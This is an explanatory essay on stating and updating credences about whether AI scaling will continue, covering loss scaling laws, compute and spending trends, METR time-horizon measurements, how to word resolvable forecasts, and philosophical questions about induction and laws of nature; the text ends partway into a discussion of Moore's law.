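# Stating and updating credences about empirical trends such as the continued scaling of AI

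## What a credence is and what it means for AI scaling to continue

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is four times as likely as a dry day. An empirical trend is a pattern in past measurements, such as a steady fall in the price of solar panels, that may or may not continue. AI scaling is one such trend. For years developers have improved AI systems by training larger models on more data with more computing power ("compute" for short), and many people expect that to keep working. No established theory guarantees that it will. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that researchers still lack a settled explanation of why the errors of language models fall as regularly as they do. A person's confidence that scaling will continue can be stated as a credence.

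A credence reflects a person's evidence and judgement about a claim, so two well-informed people can give different numbers. This makes it different from a frequency, such as a fair die landing on six in about one throw out of six, which anyone can check by throwing the die many times. The claim that an AI system will manage a particular task by the end of 2028 will come true or fail only once. Frequencies can still be evidence for such a claim, and it helps to know how often similar trends have lasted another two years, but someone has to decide which past cases are similar.

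A credence also differs from a yes-or-no prediction. People with credences of 0.55 and 0.95 would both answer "yes", but at 0.95 it makes sense to risk up to $19 to win $1, and at 0.55 only about $1.20. One failure doesn't show that a credence of 0.8 was a mistake, since claims at 0.8 should fail one time in five. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match the results over many claims, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims they give 80% come true. Under Bayes' rule, a person revises a credence by multiplying the odds in favour of the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the new evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

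All of this presupposes a definite claim. "Scaling will continue" can stand for at least three:

- the loss claim: a model's prediction error keeps falling with compute, as a fitted formula predicts;
- the input claim: the chips, electricity, data and money that go into AI keep growing;
- the capability claim: what AI systems can do, as measured by tests, keeps rising with calendar time.

### The loss claim

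A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

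Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. Under a power law, each doubling of an input reduces the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. For compute, the exponent was about 0.050, so a doubling cut the loss by about 3.4%, and halving the loss would take about 2^20, or a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range but noted that the loss must level off before reaching zero.

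Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that flattening into the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss that the formula predicts for a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, where A sets how large the penalty is and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for limited training data. The five constants (E, A, B, α and β) have no derivation from first principles; the team chose the values that best matched the losses of more than 400 models. If α were one third, for example, a model with eight times the parameters would have half the size penalty and the same data penalty.

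Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is about 6ND. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. The value of N that minimises the loss for a given C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the exponents α and β are nearly equal in practice, which means that model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

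Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how a training run's steps shrink over time. The earlier team had used one schedule length for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

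Loss kept falling with compute between 2020 and 2022, but the formula for predicting it changed. "Loss will keep falling" is therefore a safer claim than "loss will fall as this formula predicts". *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival to the 2022 formula, reports that the 2022 formula predicts large runs from small ones rather poorly, and worse as the gap in compute widens. Someone could reasonably hold a credence of 0.95 in the safer claim and a much lower one in the stricter claim.

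Both papers concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that as of 2026 pretraining still yields gains and results from reinforcement learning rise with the logarithm of training time. His interviewer, Patel, observed that no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known.

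### The input claim

The loss formula gives the loss for a model of a certain size trained on a certain amount of text, but not when, or whether, anyone will pay for such a model. This matters a lot with power laws, because each further reduction in loss by the same proportion multiplies the compute required. For example, with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the square-root rule calls for 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

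So the input claim is mostly about economics, engineering and politics. Developers need chip factories, power stations, useful text or practice tasks, and funding from investors or customers. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said this growth cannot continue forever because the economy is only so large, and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026. He also said that an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories could delay AI progress by years. Such an invasion would cut off the inputs without making the loss formula less accurate.

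### The capability claim

Most people care less about loss than about what AI systems will be able to do. The capability measure that forecasters cite most is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure for measuring it.

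1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, with six runs at each. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that model's results. One way to write it is P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^k), where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and k sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.
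4. When t equals H, the formula gives exactly one half. H is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each step up is a doubling, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. This is much faster than the long-run rate, but not the fastest rate METR has published. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

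The 27-hour figure, which people often misread, describes how hard the tasks are for humans. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system's success rate also differs between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the subject. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

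The trend is better established than any single point on it. For the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Inflating all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grew with task length would. Such an error is harder to rule out because humans had completed timed runs for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set.

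Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper difficulty with the word "rising" by arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Evidence on time horizons supports him. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability scale and found linear growth of about 0.55 units a year. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold longer time horizon. The same progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other, so anyone stating a credence that capability will "keep growing exponentially"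 has to name the scale.

### How the claims come apart

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then and mainly a product of more pretraining. It scores 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step and released more than five months earlier, scores 2.16. OpenAI published neither model's loss, but if GPT-4.5 had the lower loss that its size would predict, then the loss claim held even though the capability record did not rise. The gap of 0.07 is too small to rank the two models with confidence, but the usual trend would have raised the record by about a quarter of a unit in that time.

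The same pair also shows that capability could have kept rising during those months even if no developer had lowered pretraining loss. o1-mini scored well above OpenAI's earlier general model GPT-4o, at 1.77, through reinforcement learning, which the loss formula does not cover. Reinforcement learning may improve capability more in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

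*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. This is plausible because a developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it is a small share of the budget, but afterwards only about as fast as the whole budget grows. In November 2026, horizons were still growing tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

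A credence in the capability claim has to combine these dependencies. In an invented example, a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that the formula will hold over the next tenfold increase in compute, and 0.7 that this compute will arrive by a certain date if the formula does hold. The credence that both happen is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the capability trend has a 0.8 chance of lasting when both happen and a 0.4 chance otherwise, the credence that it lasts is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.4, or about 0.65. If the forecaster said only "I am 90% sure that scaling will continue", that would accurately report their credence in the loss formula, but most listeners would take it as a forecast about capability, for which the forecaster's credence is only about 0.65.

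## Wording the claim so that it can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast unless people who disagreed about it beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it came true. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging the outcome. For a claim about a trend, the criteria need to specify the quantity, the threshold or rate, the date, the source used to judge the outcome, the conditions assumed, and what happens if someone changes or withdraws the measure. The claim "Scaling will continue through 2028" specifies only a date that is not very precise.

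### Six choices

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. In his 2026 interview with Patel he said that this had happened at Anthropic and among some users of its models. Someone counting all the code written worldwide could reply that it hadn't. Amodei also didn't say how to count the code. AI can produce thousands of lines that nobody keeps, so its share of the lines written may be much larger than its share of the finished product. He told Patel that writing 90% of the lines is a much weaker achievement than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks.

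A single word can cause similar trouble. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the combined "annualized revenue" of three AI companies, which usually means the latest month's revenue times twelve. Epoch AI found that of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the full year's revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell. If a company's revenue grows steadily to five times its starting level over a year, the full-year total is only about half the annualized figure in December.

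The next choice is between a threshold, such as a time horizon of 100 hours, and a rate, such as a doubling time below 150 days. Thresholds are easier to understand but depend on the absolute level of the measurements. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 110 days, that would shift the date of reaching a threshold by more than four months. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

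Rates avoid most of this problem, but they depend on the period they cover. This is because, as Fithian found, a tenfold rise in the horizon is easier at some task lengths than at others. A question about doubling time should therefore specify the earliest and latest release dates of the models it includes.

Any threshold also has to lie within the range the test can measure. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, has a theoretical maximum average score of about 1.82, but some participants in the AI Digest survey forecast higher scores. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, probably has errors in 5 to 10% of its questions, so a forecast of 97% could fail no matter how good the models became. Measurements also become less certain near a test's ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as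 about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That model passed a threshold of eight hours if the central estimate decides, but not if the whole interval has to lie above the threshold.

The criteria need a deadline for releasing a model and a later date for looking up the result. Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to test every release. Published figures also change. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its horizons in March 2026, and Epoch AI raised the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis of the survey. That revision would have changed the answer to a question with a 70% threshold from "no" to "yes".

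The source used to settle a claim should also be open to inspection. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster could still use METR's published conclusion to settle a question, but would then be forecasting METR's judgement, which outsiders could only partly check.

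Adding conditions to a claim changes what the credence is about. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that a trend will last if there is no war over Taiwan and no deliberate pause in AI development, 0.3 that it will last otherwise, and 0.9 that both conditions will hold. The unconditional credence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Forecasters can state either the conditional credence of 0.8 or the unconditional credence of 0.75, as long as they say which. The conditions need criteria of their own, because "a deliberate pause" could mean anything from an international treaty to one company delaying one model. They should also exclude few cases, because a question that becomes void whenever a condition fails leaves out some of the cases in which the trend is most likely to break.

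Finally, whoever publishes a measure may withdraw it. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The AI Digest survey asked whether the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the question became void. A stricter wording, "Will OpenAI announce a high rating for persuasion by 31 December?", would have resolved to "no", but that would not have been evidence of how persuasive the models had become, because OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion. A question based on an independent test of how far models change people's minds could still have been settled.

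### When the test changes during the forecast

A measure can also keep its name while its contents change. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which had 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in most cases because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect on the results.

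METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of retesting them.

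The models had not improved between the two measurements. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The change in the estimated doubling time is still large enough to matter for a forecast. The answer to "Has the doubling time since 2024 been below 100 days?" is "no" on the original suite and "yes" on version 1.1. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days means growth of about 100-fold, and one of 89 days means almost 300-fold.

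The leading models soon outgrew version 1.1 as well. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could no longer settle a question about, say, a 24-hour horizon. The second suite, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November, used much longer tasks to measure longer horizons. It also included tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments.

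The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Criteria based on such tasks have to specify who judges, since a different panel might set a different bar.

One would have to rule out an effect of the tasks before treating the rise in doubling time from 89 days in January to 110 days in November as a slowdown, because the tasks had already moved the figure by 20 days once.

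### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how far public data can settle such questions. He set out to forecast AI capability milestones but concluded that the records would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the records instead. He collected everything available up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, 35 of them open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) and 27 closed. For each system he noted which measurements existed, who had made them and which version of a test they came from.

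Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. There is therefore very little public data for answering "Will time horizons keep rising with training compute?", particularly for the newest models. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose.

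He then compared horizons on METR's original suite with those on version 1.1, using the seven systems in his sample with results on both. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a plot of the new horizons against the old on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. So where one model's horizon was twice another's on the original suite, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives about 90 days, which accounts for nearly all of the change in doubling time that METR reported.

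Seven systems are too few to estimate such a link precisely. With this design, Costa would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. Links between other tests were even less clear. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope ranged from 0.98 to 1.98 depending on how he transformed the scores.

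The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's version 1.1. These results share tasks and methods, so they could share errors, and agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams. But the 73% probably exaggerates how much the field depends on METR, because Costa chose systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, and describes them as a sample for his audit, not a census. His selection is less likely to explain the shortage of compute figures for closed models, since outsiders can't record what companies don't disclose.

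### Narrow questions and broad ones

A question that names one test, one version and one source can usually be settled without dispute, but few people care about a test score for its own sake. They want to know whether AI can do valuable work, which a test can measure poorly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

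These ratios are less certain than they look. Naam converted scores from a composite index to get the benchmark figures, and he discusses the objection that this may be the wrong index to use. He also discusses the objection that some tasks at work may be impossible. If more than a fifth of assigned tasks were impossible, no model could complete 80% of them, however short they were. But the gap itself is not in doubt. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the overall quality of the results instead of scoring them automatically.

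One could ask the broad question, for example "Will AI do most of a software engineer's work by the end of 2028?", and appoint a panel to decide. This is closer to what people want to know, but the forecaster has to predict how the panel will interpret "most" and "work", and two panels might disagree. It's usually better to ask several narrow questions and give a separate credence that the broad claim is true if they resolve to "yes". Someone could have a credence of 0.9 that a test score will pass a threshold, but only 0.4 that passing it would mean AI can do the job. If they state both credences, a critic can see which step they disagree with.

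### Composite indices

A composite index combines many tests into one score, so that no single test decides the question. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, used this formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The capability of model m is C, the difficulty of benchmark b is D, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Researchers can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, and can extend the scale with harder benchmarks as scores on old ones reach their ceilings.

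This helps with ceilings and withdrawn tests, but the scale can move. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and reducing each α to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of one older test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. Refitting the formula to new results can still shift every model's number, so a forecast that "the best model will exceed 4.4 units" could come true because of a refit.

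Stating the claim as a ratio of gaps avoids the problem of units. On the published scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, a gap of 1.05 units. The number of GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gaps between any two models stays the same if the scale is shifted or stretched. New data can still change the models' relative positions, so the criteria should require all the scores to come from the same fit.

The formula also describes each model with a single number, although models have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of tests therefore affects the ranking. Lewis's argument that no capability measure has equal units applies to steps too, because the next step of 1.05 units may not be as big an improvement as the last.

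An index can also be hard for outsiders to reproduce. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the speed-up on AECI, an index measured at Anthropic. An index that outsiders can recalculate is safer for a public question, and Ho and colleagues have published their code. A composite index works best as a fallback in case the main measure reaches its ceiling or disappears.

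### Three questions for 2028

"Scaling will continue through 2028" can now become three questions, one for each sense of the phrase. The exact thresholds are illustrative.

1. **Loss.** Consider language-model training runs that researchers describe publicly in 2027 or 2028, reporting both the final loss and a prediction from a formula of the 2022 type, fitted only to runs with at most a tenth of the compute. For the largest such run, is the measured loss within 1% of the prediction? If there is no such run, the question is void.
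2. **Inputs.** Will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together report at least 1.5 times as much capital expenditure for calendar 2028 as for calendar 2026, according to their quarterly filings available on 31 March 2029? If a company stops reporting, leave it out of both years.
3. **Capability.** On 31 March 2029, does METR's newest task suite give a doubling time of 150 days or less for the record 50% time horizons of public models released in 2027 and 2028? All horizons must come from that one suite. If it covers fewer than six record-setting models, the Epoch Capabilities Index decides. The answer is then "yes" if the best public model released by the end of 2028 is at least 0.9 GPT-4-to-GPT-5 steps above the best one released by the end of 2026.

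The loss question tests the formula itself. With the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured, ten times the compute should reduce the loss by about 11%, so a 1% error is roughly a tenth of the expected improvement. Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models, so the answer will probably come from smaller research models.

The input question uses spending as a proxy for training compute because Costa found few compute figures for recent closed models. The proxy is imperfect because Amazon's spending also includes warehouses, and a rise in chip prices would count as growth even if nobody bought more chips.

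The capability question uses a rate because the obvious threshold would be too high to measure. If horizons doubled every 110 days from 27 hours in November 2026, they would reach about 3,500 hours by the end of 2028, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. No current suite comes close to measuring that. Requiring a single suite avoids having to link old scores to new ones. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, 0.9 steps in two years is close to a doubling every 150 days. None of the three questions excludes a war or a pause, so a credence in any of them must allow for both.

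## Judging whether a trend is a law, a regularity or an accident

A forecaster answering the three questions for 2028 will probably start from past trends. Loss has fallen, spending has grown and time horizons have lengthened, so perhaps these trends will continue. How strongly the past data support that conclusion depends on whether each trend is a law, a regularity or an accident. A regularity is a pattern that has held so far. A law would also hold in stated conditions that nobody has tried yet. An accident is a pattern whose causes don't carry over to the next case.

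In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Amodei called the term "scaling laws" a misnomer, like "Moore's law", because both are "empirical regularities" and not laws of the universe. He said that scaling would probably continue and that he would bet on it, but he wasn't certain. He said we have "nothing but inductive inference" for expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten.

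### Hume's problem

Inductive inference goes from cases people have observed to cases they haven't. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies it, and Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Inferring the future from the past seems to assume that nature will carry on as before. Logic alone can't prove this assumption, because nature could change course without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because arguing that the assumption has held so far and will therefore keep holding takes it for granted. Hume thought that we make such inferences from habit, not reasoning, and can't help making them, but he didn't conclude that we should stop.

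Amodei's defence of his bet is circular in the same way. He told Fridman that experts had given reasons at every stage why scaling would stop, and that each time developers either found a way round the obstacle or overcame it with more scaling. He had seen this often enough to expect it again, which is an induction about earlier inductions. Henderson reports that some philosophers accept such arguments as a useful check that our beliefs are consistent, but they can't persuade anyone who doubts induction. Someone who always expects the opposite of the past could defend that rule in the same way, by arguing that it has usually failed and so should now succeed.

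The philosopher John Norton offers forecasters a more useful response. He argues that no general principle of uniformity lies behind all inductions, and that each one depends on particular facts about its subject. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That perfect record gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one, because we know that people get a year older each birthday. The particular facts need inductive support of their own, and philosophers disagree about whether this chain of support ever ends. Forecasters can still apply Norton's view by finding out which facts a projection depends on and checking them.

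### Goodman's riddle on a growth curve

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations don't determine which pattern to project into the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

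Suppose one forecaster says that AI time horizons double every 110 days, and another says that they do so until the end of 2027 and then stay flat. For the end of 2028, the first expects about 3,500 hours and the second expects about 350. Any result from before 2028 is equally probable on both views, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't change the odds between them.

Goodman argued that we can't reject the second view just because it mentions an arbitrary date, since whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of "grue" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green). Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green". He proposed preferring whichever term people have used more often in past projections, a property he called entrenchment.

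Entrenchment rules out "exponential until 2027", which nobody has a habit of projecting. It doesn't help much when both descriptions are familiar. An S-curve looks exponential early on, and forecasters have long projected both shapes. The choice of horizontal axis causes a similar problem. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year while horizons have grown tenfold. "Horizons grow tenfold every year" and "horizons grow tenfold with every fourfold increase in compute" then describe the same data. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the first description still implies tenfold growth in horizons, but the second implies only about 3.2-fold. A forecaster has to know what drives the trend to choose between them.

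### What a law adds to a good record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses two statements that philosophers often use to explain laws: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Both are presumably true, but only the second looks like a law. A mile-wide uranium sphere could never exist because it would be far above the critical mass, at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Someone with enough gold could make a mile-wide gold sphere, but none exists because nobody has that much.

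This is what philosophers mean when they say that laws support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in circumstances that haven't arisen. For AI, one such claim is that a model ten times as large would have had the loss the formula gives. A much less plausible one is that horizons would have kept doubling on schedule even if investors had halved their funding.

Many laws also come with conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) contrasts the laws of physics with those of fields such as biology and economics, which typically hold only "other things being equal". Even a simple physical rule can need such a clause. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends. Nobody can list every possible interference, but if the clause just means "unless something interferes", no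 observation could contradict the rule. "Scaling will continue unless something stops it" is empty in the same way. Amodei gave Fridman a more informative condition, that network size, training time and data have to grow together, just as a chemical reaction stops when one of its ingredients runs out.

Philosophers disagree about what laws of nature are. David Armstrong held that a law is a real connection between properties, so that being uranium makes it impossible to be a mile-wide sphere. David Lewis held that the laws are just the statements in the best summary of everything that ever happens, and that nothing further makes the regularities hold. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Lewis objected that Armstrong had only given his connection a name, "necessitation", and that a name can't make one thing necessitate another.

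The choice between Armstrong's and Lewis's views matters to a forecaster who wants to argue that scaling will continue because it is a law. Armstrong's laws are supposed to explain their instances, so evidence for a law would also be evidence about the next case. Lewis's summary covers the future as well as the past, so whether scaling is a law depends partly on whether it continues. Calling it a law therefore assumes that it will continue, and can't be evidence that it will. But the two views lead to much the same research. On both, the uranium statement gets its status from what nuclear physics implies about uranium, and counting spheres wouldn't settle the matter.

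A pattern can deserve a high credence without being a law. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, there are a hundred men in a room, and the first fifty you ask all say that they are third sons. No law makes men in rooms third sons, but it's reasonable to become more confident that the next man is one too, since someone may have invited them for that reason. So even if scaling is only a regularity, that is a weak reason to expect it to stop.

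Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, replaces the choice between law and accident with a matter of degree. He asks whether a relationship would survive an intervention, meaning a change to one variable that doesn't disturb the other causes of the outcome. Barometer readings predict storms because air pressure affects both. If someone nails the needle in place, the reading no longer predicts the weather. The date on a chart of AI progress is a bit like the barometer reading. Horizons have risen with the date because funding, chips and research have grown. If those stopped growing, the passage of another 110 days would not by itself double the horizon.

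### Six working tests

These ideas suggest six things to check about a trend.

1. The range of magnitudes. If a pattern has held over a millionfold range, one more tenfold step is a modest extension. If it has held over a tenfold range, the same step doubles the range on a logarithmic scale.
2. The breadth of settings. A pattern that different teams find in different materials or subjects is less likely to come from one team's methods.
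3. A known mechanism. This helps to choose between curves that fit the past equally well.
4. Known limits. It's better to know where a trend must end than to have no idea, even though a trend with no known limit may look safer.
5. Stability under intervention. The best evidence comes from people who deliberately changed the inputs and found that the relationship held.
6. Dependence on continued human effort. If people have to keep a trend going, a forecast of the trend is partly a forecast of what they will do.

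A trend can hold across many settings and still break when someone intervenes. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, describes how the physicist Felix Auerbach noticed in the early 20th century that a German city's population was roughly that of the largest city divided by its rank. Dresden, the sixth-largest, should have had a sixth of Berlin's population, and the actual ratio was 1 to 6.22. The pattern also appears in other countries. But Altmann regards such statistical laws as fundamentally different from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and notes that they can fail in controlled settings. For example, a government could break Auerbach's rule by moving people from one city to another.

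A good fit also doesn't reveal a mechanism. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* reports that the applied mathematicians Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argue that many studies of power laws rest on poor statistics and explain little about what produces the pattern. This is a reason to treat the third test separately from the first two.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches), and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has about 92 billion. That is a 40-million-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every two years.

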